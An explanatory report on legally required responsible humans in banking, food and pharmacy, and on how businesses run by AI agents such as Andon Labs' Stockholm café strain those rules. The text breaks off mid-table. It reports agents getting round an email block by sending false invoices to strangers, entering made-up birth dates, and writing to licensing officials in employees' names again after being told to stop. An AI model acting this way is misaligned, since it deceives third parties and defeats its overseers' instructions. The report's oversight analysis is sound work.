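# Named responsible humans in regulated trades and businesses run by AI

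## What is a designated responsible human, and why do AI-run businesses test the idea?

A bank in the United Kingdom must have a money laundering reporting officer, a single person who receives reports from staff about suspicious customers and payments and decides which to pass on to the National Crime Agency. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, must approve the officer before they take up the post. If the officer does the job badly, the FCA can fine them personally and ban them from such work, whether or not it also punishes the bank.

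The officer is an example of a designated responsible human, a natural person whom the law requires a business to name as answerable for a regulated activity. US states require a pharmacy to name a pharmacist-in-charge, a licensed pharmacist who answers for its compliance. EU law requires a medicines manufacturer to employ a Qualified Person, an expert who must certify each batch before release. These people do very different work, but in each case the business stays responsible for what it does, and the named person cannot claim that somebody else was in charge.

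### Natural and legal persons

Lawyers use "person" for two things. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can own property, hold licences, sue and be sued. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster*, a paper against granting personhood to AI, that tradition credits Pope Innocent IV with the idea of a *persona ficta*, which he used around 1250 to describe how a monastery could hold rights. Innocent added that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from those of a human being.

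The main reason to name a responsible human as well as a company is that a person can lose savings, a profession and liberty when something goes wrong, and knows this beforehand. A company can be fined or lose its licence, but it cannot go to prison, and any fine falls on shareholders who mostly had no say in the matter.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as ordering, paying or writing to people. At present it is neither kind of person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, started from this premise in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of its statement, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility for the harm they cause has to fall on people and companies. Hoel and Aguirre add that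 at least four US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society attaches to an "addressable" entity, meaning one that others can identify, communicate with and make bear consequences. Humans are addressable through their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies through their registration, headquarters and designated agents. A designated responsible human makes a regulated activity addressable too, by tying it to a physical person.

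### Liability, accountability and oversight

The phrase "is responsible" can mean at least three things, and much confusion about AI comes from failing to distinguish them. Suppose a town lets a swimming pool open only if the company that owns it names a pool manager. One morning the chlorine pump fails and several swimmers end up in hospital.

Liability determines who must pay or be punished. In the pool example, the company compensates the swimmers, and a court may fine the company, the manager, or both. Accountability determines who must explain what happened and correct it. The manager does this by going through the log book with the town's inspector and later replacing the pump. Oversight determines who watches the activity and can intervene while it is going on. At the pool, this might be an attendant who tests the water every two hours and can order everyone out.

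One person can carry all three, but any one can easily exist without the others. An insurer can pay the swimmers in full without anyone learning why the pump failed. Strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence, makes that outcome more likely because the swimmers can win without showing what went wrong. The attendant may watch the water all day and owe nobody an explanation. A regulator who hears that a company "remains liable" for its AI therefore knows who will pay, but not whether anyone can explain the decision or could have stopped it.

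### What a rule can demand of the named person

A rule that requires a named person can have up to five elements. The least demanding rule requires only *identity*, meaning that the manager's name is on the pool's licence and the inspector knows whom to call. A stricter rule adds *qualification*, in this case a certificate in water treatment and rescue. *Presence* means that the manager must be at the pool while people swim. *Power to stop the activity* means that the manager can clear the water and lock the doors, and that the owner cannot overrule this to protect revenue. *Exposure to personal sanction* means that the manager may personally face a fine, a ban or a prosecution for letting the water tests lapse.

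The elements depend on one another. A manager who can be punished but has no power is held responsible for things they could not prevent. One who has power but faces no sanction has little reason to risk annoying the owner, and one who is present but unqualified will not understand what they see.

Regimes differ in which elements they require, and the title of a post does not reliably show which ones apply. EU cosmetics law, for example, requires a "responsible person" for every product on the market but lets a company fill the role. EU food law puts its main duty on the food business operator, who may be a natural or legal person. EU medical device law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to have a human with stated qualifications as the "person responsible for regulatory compliance". Where a company may fill the role, presence means very little and personal sanction is reduced to a corporate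 fine.

### The assumption of knowledge and control

All of these rules assume that the responsible person can understand how things go wrong and can act to prevent it. The assumption is easy to miss because it holds for ordinary machinery. The pool manager knows, or can learn from a manual, how chlorine pumps fail, and can test the water, service the pump, or close the pool. Punishing a manager who did none of this seems fair, and the prospect of punishment gives the next manager a reason to test the water.

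Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, found this assumption in the regulation of online platforms, data protection and UK financial services, and in the EU's AI Act. Regulators assume that the humans inside a firm can predict the risks of its activity, put controls in place and explain any failure afterwards. UK financial regulation makes this explicit by attaching duties to individual managers, while the others leave it implicit. Reed and colleagues also draw on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the point that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time, because preventing harm requires both knowing when to act and being able to do so.

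When an AI system only analyses information and a human decides, the human still answers for the decision, although there is a clear risk of people drifting into approving whatever the system suggests. For Reed and colleagues, the difficulty begins with agents. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means, revises them as new information comes in, can recruit other AI systems as assistants, and then acts directly by placing orders and making payments. They call the user's control over the goal "goal autonomy" and the agent's control over the means "solution autonomy".

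This division is awkward for regulation, which is mostly about means. A pool or a pharmacy is allowed to make money; the rules govern how it does so, and the user has handed over those decisions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) contains a crude example. The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. When email providers blocked one of them, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. (The experimenters voided the invoices.) The goal was ordinary, but a human who pursued it this way would have committed fraud.

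Reed and colleagues reject the comparison with employers, who have always answered for staff who choose their own means, because they think an AI agent is harder to predict than an employee. It imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause. Its tolerance for a given risk may differ a good deal from its user's, in ways that are hard to spot or correct. Its explanations are also unreliable, because they can sound plausible without having any connection with how it reached the decision. The relevant knowledge is also divided among companies. The developer of a model knows some of its weaknesses but not how a given firm will use it. A second company often adapts the model before it reaches the regulated firm, which knows its own business but may never hear of the faults the other two have found.

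Under data protection law, an organisation largely cannot excuse itself by saying that no human made the decision. When a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument and held that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible. If the duty is to achieve an outcome rather than to take care, the agent's autonomy seems irrelevant. Reed and colleagues think these duties are less strict in practice. Regulators go easier on firms that follow their guidance, and they mainly ask for a system for managing risk, which can reduce failures but never rule them out. The standard becomes something like due diligence, so it matters again what anyone could have foreseen.

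The argument is a legal analysis and includes no measurements of how firms behave. Taken too far, it would also undermine holding managers responsible for human employees. No manager can foresee what each of two hundred employees will do on a given day, yet managers can still be held responsible under the law. They control broader matters, such as whom to hire, what employees may spend and when to send them home. Much the same is true of an agent. Reed and colleagues themselves say that a firm must use technical means to restrict what its agent can do, and that reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. They claim only that holding firms responsible on the basis of human foresight may become "increasingly unworkable", not that regulators can no longer hold firms responsible at all. Their case is therefore strongest against rules that judge the named person by what they should have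 known, and much weaker against a rule that gives that person a working off switch.

### Businesses that an AI runs

In most companies, an AI agent handles one task among many, alongside human managers. The hard case is the AI-run business, in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day management decisions, whoever owns the business and whoever does the physical work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has set up several. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes its shop Andon Market, where an agent named Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. *The barista is human* (AP, 2026) describes its café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee and an agent manages nearly everything else. Humans are still involved in some decisions. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended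 dismissing an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

In late 2026, AI agents can open and operate a small business but cannot yet run one at a profit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the leading models ran fifteen real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they made 12 sales and a combined loss of $2,742. Agents do better in simulation, where the top model on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average.

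The models' conduct matters more to a named human than their profits. All three models in the real-money test worked under the same rules but behaved differently. By Faisal's account, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Three days of trading is a small sample, but the results fit what Reed and colleagues say about risk tolerance. An owner who swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how the business handles legal forms.

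### How accountability empties out

There are three ways in which a business like this can end up with nobody who really answers for it.

An AI-run business may have no named responsible human. Leibo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it eventually does harm, no responsible person can be found. Less extreme versions already appear in proposed laws. Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026). A Delaware draft, which Quinn reported in November had not yet been introduced, would let an AI agent be the legally recognised manager of a company inside a supervised test programme. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware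 Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, each such company would have one member, a human or an organisation, with a duty to keep it adequately funded. That duty would help ensure that someone can pay, but it would not oblige the member to explain the company's decisions. If the member is an organisation, the regulator would also be dealing with another company rather than a person.

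A business may also name someone who has no power. This nominal holder supplies an identity, and perhaps a qualification, and takes the punishment, while the AI agent or its owner keeps making the decisions.

In the remaining case, the named person has the authority to stop the business but cannot follow what the AI is doing well enough to know when to use it. This case is harder to see from outside because the paperwork is in order. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight is meaningful only when the reviewer has visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. Without visibility, the rest becomes, in their word, "performative". Firms may even prefer thin monitoring because it lets them plead ignorance of a problem, whereas thorough monitoring creates evidence that they knew.

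None of the five elements directly guards against this. Qualification comes closest, but the pool manager's certificate covers chlorine and rescue, not the agent that now orders the chemicals, draws up the rota and sets the interval between water tests. A certified manager could be at the pool all day, have full power to close it and be liable to prosecution, and still not know that the agent had lengthened the interval from two hours to six.

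## Who must be named to run a food business, and what happened when an AI opened a café?

The town in the pool example would not let a pool open without a named manager, but EU food law does not require a named human to sign for the food at a café, even one run by AI. Under Article 3 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, the food business operator may be a company, and a company that owns a café is normally its operator.

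The operator must not sell unsafe food, must know who supplied each ingredient, and must withdraw food that it has reason to think is unsafe. Regulation 852/2004, on food hygiene, also requires the operator to register every premises with the authorities and to maintain a permanent procedure for controlling hazards, based on a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

In a café that makes egg sandwiches, for example, the operator lists what could go wrong, such as bacteria multiplying in warm egg mayonnaise. The operator then identifies the step where control is essential, which is refrigeration, and sets a limit, say 8°C. Someone reads the thermometer at fixed times. The operator decides beforehand what to do when the reading is too high (throw the sandwiches away), checks now and then that the routine works, and keeps records for the inspector. A small café can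 do most of this by following an industry guide, because the regulation lets operators fit the procedure to the size of the business.

Regulation 852/2004 refers to people who work in a food business but does not require them to be named. The operator must ensure that food handlers are supervised and trained, and that those responsible for the hazard procedure have had adequate training in HACCP. Since 2021 the operator must also maintain a "food safety culture" to which its management is committed. The drafters evidently had humans in mind. If an AI agent writes the hazard procedure, an operator might argue that the training rule does not apply, because a language model cannot take a hygiene course. The better reading is that a trained human must be responsible for the procedure whoever drafts it, because an AI cannot hold a legal responsibility. Even on that reading, the operator does not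 have to tell the authorities who the human is.

### What a Swedish café files, and with whom

In Sweden, the operator registers a café with the municipality. The form gives the operator's name, its company or personal number, the address and the kind of food handling planned. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that an operator that opens without registering risks a sanction. Registration is a notification rather than a licence, so the municipality does not examine anyone's character or knowledge before the café opens. It adds the café to the premises it inspects, and an inspector visits later.

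A café also has to deal with other authorities. The company registers with the Swedish Companies Registration Office, and the Tax Agency handles its taxes and cash register. Tables on the pavement require a permit from the police, who consult the municipality. Serving alcohol requires a licence from the municipality.

Some of these rules require named humans, but for reasons unrelated to food. Tax law makes cafés keep a daily register of everyone working, to discourage undeclared labour. Company law requires a Swedish limited company to have a board, and only natural persons may sit on it. An inspector who needs to find a human can therefore usually look up the directors. The directors do not have to know anything about food or to have ever visited the café.

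### Where the law wants a person in the room

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration publishes a model Food Code, which states and counties adopt with their own changes. The 2022 edition requires a restaurant's permit holder to ensure that a "person in charge" is present during all hours of operation. The permit holder may be a company, but the person in charge must be an individual. Unless the local authority considers the restaurant to be of minimal risk, that individual must also be a certified food protection manager, which means they have passed an accredited exam.

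The person in charge must make sure that staff wash their hands, cook and cool food properly, and stay away from food when they are ill. An inspector can test them on the spot by asking, for example, which symptoms mean a worker must go home. The person in charge has more limited authority, though. If sewage backs up into the kitchen or customers start falling ill, the Code requires the permit holder to stop operating. The permit holder also loses the most if the permit is suspended.

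Japan has required nearly every food business to appoint a food hygiene supervisor for each site since June 2021. Licensed cooks and nutritionists qualify automatically, and anyone else can take a course of about a day. The supervisor looks after hygiene under the operator's instructions and tells the operator what needs to change. The operator must respect that advice, which gives the supervisor some standing against an owner who wants to save money, but not a veto. Factories that make certain riskier products, such as processed meat and food additives, need a more highly qualified person, for instance a vet, a pharmacist or someone with a relevant degree.

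The table compares these posts on the five elements. Its last column covers the person who must be present when a Swedish café or restaurant serves alcohol.

| | EU food business operator | US person in charge | Japanese food hygiene supervisor | Swedish alcohol serving manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A company is enough | An individual, whom the permit holder chooses | An individual for each site | An individual, whom the licence holder reports to the municipality |
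| Qualification | Training for staff, but no named holder | Accredited exam, with exceptions for low-risk places | Professional licence or short course | At least 20 and suitable for the task |
| Presence | None | All hours of operation | Attached to the site, not always there | Whole serving time |
| Power to stop the activity | Lies with the operator | Directs staff; the duty to close is the permit holder's | Advice that the operator must respect | Can and must refuse to serve drunk or underage customers |
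| Personal sanction | Only through criminal law | Mostly falls on the permit holder | Mostly falls on the operator | Prosecution for unlawful serving |

An AI-run café could easily satisfy the American rule by sending a barista to take the exam. The barista would be qualified and always present, and might well prevent some illness. Researchers have compared inspection results with and without certified managers. But an owner or an AI agent that controls the budget would still decide whether to buy a new fridge. None of the three food regimes gives a named human the right to close the kitchen against the owner's wishes.

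### Who did what at Andon Café

Andon Labs tested the European version of these rules in Stockholm in the spring of 2026. Its staff signed a lease in the Vasastan district and handed it to Mona, an AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona ran on Google's Gemini model at the time. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reports that Mona's instructions were short: run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary.

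Mona read the lease and listed tasks by urgency, with food business registration, the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit near the top. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. It turned down applicants with doctorates and engineering backgrounds because they had never worked with speciality coffee, and hired two baristas. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* notes that Mona also invited candidates to in-person interviews, which it could not attend. The café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026).

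Most of this account comes from Andon Labs' own post, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, and the company has an interest in telling a good story. One reader on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected that such accounts mean little without a list of the steps that humans performed. The reader argued that the AI is not managing anything if a person posts the advert, collects the applications and asks a chatbot to choose.

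In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told a visiting reporter that the first line of the job advert said an AI was hiring, and that Mona had interviewed him over Zoom. By June he was arguing with Mona about equipment. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the cash register and the technical side but seldom comes by.

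None of this makes Mona an employer or an operator in law. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs formally employs every worker, so Mona could choose a barista, but only a company could enter into the contract. The food business operator is most likely Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company. The Northern Voices found it listed on the café's website as the company that operates the business. Andon Labs seems to have used the name Vectorview in the past, since its profile at the investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, still has "vectorview" in its web address. Only the city's food register could confirm that Vectorview AB is the operator. A company operating the café would meet the requirement in Article 3, and the city would have no reason to ask who or what manages it.

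The employment contracts are of practical use to the baristas. Mona messaged them at midnight and asked them to buy supplies with their own credit cards on their way to work. A barista who wants the money back or the messages to stop has a claim against the employer and can take it to people who can overrule the agent.

### Permits with and without a human signature

Mona's most direct obstacle was BankID, an electronic ID that Swedish banks issue to their customers and that Swedes use to log in to government services and sign documents. It is tied to a personal identity number, which an AI agent does not have, so it keeps AI agents out even though nobody designed it to. An owner who registers a company or applies for tax status online has to log in and sign with an electronic ID, so these filings involve at least one identifiable human.

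The police permit for outdoor seating was an exception. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs explaining that the police e-service did not require BankID. Mona applied without it. The agent enclosed a sketch of the seating that it had generated without seeing the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit.

Food registration is less clear. Brooks reports that Mona secured a permit for food handling, and Business Today also credits Mona with the application, but Brooks does not mention who signed it or how. Mona may have filed the form alone, or a person at Andon Labs may have logged in and submitted Mona's draft. The difference matters less than it seems, because a BankID signature proves only that a particular human approved a form at a particular moment. It does not prove that they read the form or give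 them any role in the café afterwards.

Willison thinks it unethical to let an agent take up the time of police officers and suppliers who never agreed to be in an experiment. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". He wants a human operator to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. Some readers on Hacker News replied that small business owners also send in bad drawings and panic about orders. They do, but an owner who does loses time and reputation, while an agent loses almost nothing by sending another email. Under Willison's rule, the operator would have caught the sketch. The rule would also put a person back in charge of nearly everything a café manager does, since most of the job is writing to other people.

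### The alcohol licence

Mona's worst conduct was writing to the city's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee. According to PYMNTS, it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it then did it again in another employee's name.

This is a serious failure in a system that relies on named people. An official who receives an email from a named employee assumes that a human being wrote it and can be asked about it later. Of the five elements, identity is the easiest for an agent to fake. The second episode is more worrying than the first because it happened despite a direct instruction. Reed and colleagues' view that firms must restrict their agents by technical means fits this case. Andon Labs could have set up the email system so that every message carried Mona's own name.

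Neither PYMNTS nor Fresh Cup reports that the café received an alcohol licence, and an AI agent would find one hard to get under the Swedish Alcohol Act. Applicants must show that their personal and financial circumstances make them suitable, and the municipality checks their criminal record and whether they pay their taxes. They must also be at least 20 years old and pass a test on alcohol law. A company may apply, but the municipality then examines the people with significant influence over it, such as directors and main owners, and people in that group take the test. While the café serves alcohol, the licence holder or a serving manager must be on the premises.

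Mona could probably pass the written test for an alcohol licence, but it has no age, criminal record or tax history to check, and it cannot stand behind a bar. Food registration raises none of these problems because the municipality registers a business without judging the applicant. The rules differ because lawmakers had different fears. Food law mainly covers temperatures and dirt, which an inspector can check after the café has opened. Alcohol law also aims to keep out people who might sell to teenagers or hide income, so officials try to identify them before granting a licence.

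The personal tests of the applicant have become more important since Mona's emails. Until the end of May 2026, a place that served alcohol also needed a kitchen, and Andon Café has no stove. The requirements for a kitchen, food and seating ended on 1 June, according to verksamt.se's *Food service requirement abolished*, on Sweden's official business portal, so a café with little more than a coffee machine can now apply. Once a licence is granted, the municipality is still the main supervisor and the police join it for on-site checks, as Bodens kommun's *Supervision of alcohol serving licences* explains.

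The Act prevents an AI from holding a licence, but a business run by an AI could still get one. The directors of Vectorview AB could take the test, show clean records and report a barista as serving manager. Mona could then choose the wine, set the prices and write the rota. Licensing officials look for hidden owners, but they have no procedure for deciding whether software is law-abiding. The barista would at least provide a check on one decision, because the law requires them to refuse to serve drunk customers, whatever Mona's sales target is.

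### The first seven months

The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. Curiosity helped sales a good deal. One customer paid 9,000 kronor for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid 3,000 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

Mona's purchases became a local joke. It ordered 120 eggs and, when the staff explained that they had no stove, suggested a high-speed oven in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest items, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When earlier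 orders fall outside that limit, the agent can no longer take them into account.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak noticed that Mona, previously relaxed, now counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. It still booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

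The screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000. Brooks had given a lower starting budget in May, a little over $21,000, and attributed much of the early spending to one-off setup costs. Business had not recovered by November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue.

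### Who answers for a bad sandwich

Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Nobody is known to have fallen ill at the café, but one of Mona's decisions is relevant to the question. Grzelczak wanted a proper fridge for the sandwiches, but Mona looked at the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. He later pointed out that sandwiches made in advance were going bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop the practice.

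Suppose that he had not spoken up, and that a customer had become seriously ill after eating one.

The food inspector would have the easiest job. The operator must keep food cold enough, so the inspector could order Vectorview AB, or whichever company is on the register, to buy a fridge or stop selling sandwiches. The inspector could also attach a financial penalty to the order, regardless of who chose the cold plate. Finding out what had gone wrong would be harder. Grzelczak could describe the sandwiches, but he did not make the purchase. Mona might no longer have access to any record of its reasons, and might produce a plausible explanation instead. Receipts and emails would probably still show what the agent had bought and from whom, which would satisfy the rule on tracing ingredients but not explain the decision.

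A prosecutor would need to identify a human who had acted intentionally or negligently. Swedish law makes it a crime to negligently cause someone an illness that is more than minor, and the Food Act has its own penalties, which since 2019 have included prison for the more serious offences. The barista who made the sandwich was the person most directly involved, but he least deserves prosecution because he had asked for a fridge. Swedish courts normally hold the managing director or the board responsible when a company breaks rules of this kind. Directors can delegate that responsibility, but only clearly and to someone with the competence and authority to carry it. Mona could not receive such a delegation because it cannot commit a crime, so the managing director or the board would remain responsible.

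The prosecutor would then have to show that the directors had been negligent. This might not be difficult at Andon Café, because the company had published its agent's mistakes and advertised them on a shelf in the shop. The directors would struggle to claim that they were surprised when Mona misjudged something involving food. The case would be weaker against a café owner who had bought an AI manager with good reviews and seen it work well for a year. If nobody had been negligent, the company might also avoid a fine, since a Swedish corporate fine requires that somebody committed an offence in the course of the business. American prosecutors have an easier task, because in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a food company's president who had the authority to correct insanitary conditions and had not done so.

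The customer would sue the company. Swedish product liability is strict, and a café that prepares a sandwich counts as its producer. The customer would still have to prove that the sandwich was unsafe and that it made them ill, which is often hard a day or two and several meals later. The barista is unlikely to have to pay, because Swedish law makes employees pay for damage they cause at work only in exceptional circumstances. The customer may also become able to sue the developer of the AI model, under a new EU directive that extends strict liability to software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect led to the illness, so suing the café would still be simpler.

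A customer who wins a claim might not recover much. If the money shown on the screen in June had been everything the operator owned, a customer who had spent a month in hospital would have had less than $2,000 to claim against, apart from any insurance. Andon Labs can pay more than that, but an AI-run café set up as its own company, with no parent company or insurer, might not be able to.

Karakaya's question therefore has better answers than it seems, at least for Andon Café. A company must fix the fault and compensate the customer, and its directors may face prosecution. But EU food law did not require any particular person to know about the cold plate before anyone fell ill. Under the American Code, Grzelczak or a colleague would have had that duty, with a certificate on the wall, though Mona could still have turned down the fridge.

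### When the AI only recommends

Britain kept the EU definition of a food business operator after leaving the EU, so a British café can also have a company as its operator. The Science Council that advises the UK's Food Standards Agency has recommended that AI should only support decisions. Under that advice a human would make the decisions, but UK food law does not require a business to name that person.

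Andon Market, the company's gift shop in San Francisco, shows the arrangement in practice. A gift shop does not need a qualified person to answer for it, and no rule about shops required Andon Labs to put a human between its agent Luna and the staff. The company still had a human review Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee who had repeatedly come late. The review mattered because, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and had to be reminded of it.

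Dismissals are rare and obviously serious, but the choice between a fridge and a cold plate looked like a small saving on equipment. A human who had to approve only important decisions would probably never have seen it, and one who had to approve every purchase would be doing most of Mona's job. Andon Café avoided the problem because a barista who had no duty to supervise Mona noticed the sandwiches.

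## What must a pharmacist-in-charge do, and how much of it could an AI take over?

A US pharmacy cannot get a licence until it names its pharmacist-in-charge (Ohio's term is "responsible person"), whereas a café in Stockholm can open without naming anyone who knows about food. The pharmacist-in-charge is responsible for how drugs are stored, recorded and dispensed, and usually also works there as an ordinary pharmacist. The pharmacy's owner may be a chain with thousands of shops.

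### The post in California, Ohio and Texas

All three states require the pharmacist-in-charge to be a licensed pharmacist. California also requires a course of about an hour, and the California Board of Pharmacy's *Designation of Pharmacist-in-Charge* (2024) lists "Legal prohibitions for a pharmacy owner to subvert the PIC" among the course's subjects. Candidates must then declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have read the relevant laws. Since July 2026, out-of-state pharmacies that serve Californians have also needed a California-licensed pharmacist-in-charge.

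States differ on how many pharmacies one pharmacist-in-charge may run. Texas requires a full-time pharmacist-in-charge, who normally runs only one pharmacy. California allows two if they are no more than 50 miles apart by road, and a pharmacist may refuse the second without being punished. Ohio allows one unless its board approves more. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pharmacy Leadership and the Law* notes that some states allow three.

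Ohio's rules will soon specify how many hours a pharmacy's responsible person must be on site. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Responsible person* rule now requires only "a sufficient amount of time" there. From 1 February 2027 the minimum will be 20 hours a week, or half the opening hours at a pharmacy that opens for less than 40 hours a week, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Responsible Person Requirements for Licensure* (2026). One pharmacist will then be able to head two pharmacies, provided that neither has a recent disciplinary record for lost drugs and neither opens for more than 20 hours a day. A fixed minimum makes it harder for someone to be the named pharmacist at a pharmacy they never visit. But a pharmacy that opens twelve hours a day, seven days a week, could comply even if its named pharmacist were there less than a quarter of the time. Other pharmacists cover the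 remaining hours, because almost every state requires a pharmacist on duty.

When the post falls vacant, California lets the owner appoint an interim pharmacist for up to 120 days. Ohio's new rule, set out in the Register of Ohio's *Responsible person* (2026), is tighter. If the responsible person dies, resigns without warning or loses the job, the board can let a pharmacist from another pharmacy cover both for 31 days, working at least ten hours a week in each, but it cannot renew this permission. A new responsible person must also count all the controlled drugs on the premises on the first day, which helps to show who was responsible when any later shortage began.

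The states differ most in how much power they give the pharmacist-in-charge. In California, the owner must give the pharmacist-in-charge "adequate authority" to keep the pharmacy within the law. In Texas, the owner is responsible for all administrative and operational functions, and the pharmacist-in-charge "may advise" on them. The 2024 text of the Texas Administrative Code's *Personnel* rule makes the owner responsible for policies on buying and security and for providing equipment. An owner who is not a pharmacist must consult one. An AI agent could do this work for a Texas owner without taking over anything the law assigns to the pharmacist-in-charge.

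### What the board can do to the pharmacist and the pharmacy

A state board can fine pharmacists, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke their licences, and it can take similar action against a pharmacy's licence. A pharmacist who loses their licence can no longer practise in that state, whereas a chain that loses one pharmacy's licence still has its other shops.

A pharmacist-in-charge may face discipline for things they did not know about. In *Sternberg v. California State Board of Pharmacy* (2015), a technician had stolen more than 200,000 opioid tablets without the pharmacist-in-charge noticing, and the court upheld the board's action against the pharmacist. The California Board of Pharmacy's *The Role of the Pharmacist-in-Charge* (2025) cites the case as authority for strict liability over the pharmacy's stock. If an AI agent ordered the drugs, a California pharmacist-in-charge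 would presumably still be liable for missing tablets, including those from orders they never saw.

### Britain's two posts

Great Britain splits the job between two roles. A company that owns pharmacies must have a superintendent pharmacist, who oversees pharmacy services across the whole business. Each shop must also have a responsible pharmacist, who is in charge of it at a particular time. A chain with 300 shops therefore has one superintendent and, when every shop is open, 300 responsible pharmacists. A responsible pharmacist's duty ends when another pharmacist signs in, whereas an American pharmacist-in-charge keeps the post on days off.

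A responsible pharmacist may head only one pharmacy at a time and may be absent for up to two hours a day. The regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), asked in a recent consultation whether to keep both limits. The National Pharmacy Association (2026), which represents pharmacy owners, wanted to keep them and warned that longer absences could lead to remote supervision. The PDA, a pharmacists' union, agreed. The Company Chemists' Association, which represents the large chains, complained in *CCA responds to GPhC's consultation on draft rules and standards* that the drafts did not fit how pharmacies currently work.

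The drafts kept both limits (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Proposed standards for responsible and superintendent pharmacists ‘risk patient safety’*). In October 2026 the GPhC's council delayed final approval to ask for clarification (Fitness to Practise News, *GPhC Council considers new standards and rules for Responsible Pharmacists*, 2026). The GPhC has since published the final standards, which take effect on 10 December (Latest Health News, *General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) publishes new standards for responsible pharmacists*, 2026). The October papers also proposed giving owners 28 days to replace a superintendent who leaves (Marshall, *Pharmacy owners may have 28 days to appoint new superintendent pharmacist*, 2026).

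The law on supervision has loosened, though the limits on absence have not changed. Since 7 January 2026 a pharmacist has been able to authorise any member of the team to hand over a prescription that a pharmacist has already checked and bagged. From 10 December a pharmacist can also authorise a registered technician to dispense medicines or to supervise others who do. Pharmacy Business notes that the pharmacist and the technician will both be responsible for the work. An AI agent cannot register as a technician, so a pharmacist cannot share responsibility with an AI agent in this way.

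### One prescription, from receipt to handover

Suppose that a woman in Texas who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, develops a chest infection. Her doctor prescribes an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. (In a few cases the prescriber may itself be software, since Utah has let an AI system renew some prescriptions in a trial.)

The prescription arrives electronically, and a technician completes the entry in the pharmacy's system. A pharmacist verifies the entry and compares the order with the patient's other medicines. The software flags the warfarin, but the pharmacist has to decide whether the warning matters and whether to ring the doctor. If the order stands, the pharmacist selects the product, and a technician or a robot counts the tablets and labels the bottle. The pharmacist makes a final check and tells the patient what to watch for, such as unusual bruising, and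 an assistant takes the money.

The table lists the same steps. The middle column gives the Texas rules, and the last column covers an AI agent that manages the shop but performs none of the reserved steps.

| Step | What software, robots or technicians do | What Texas reserves to a pharmacist | What an AI manager could control |
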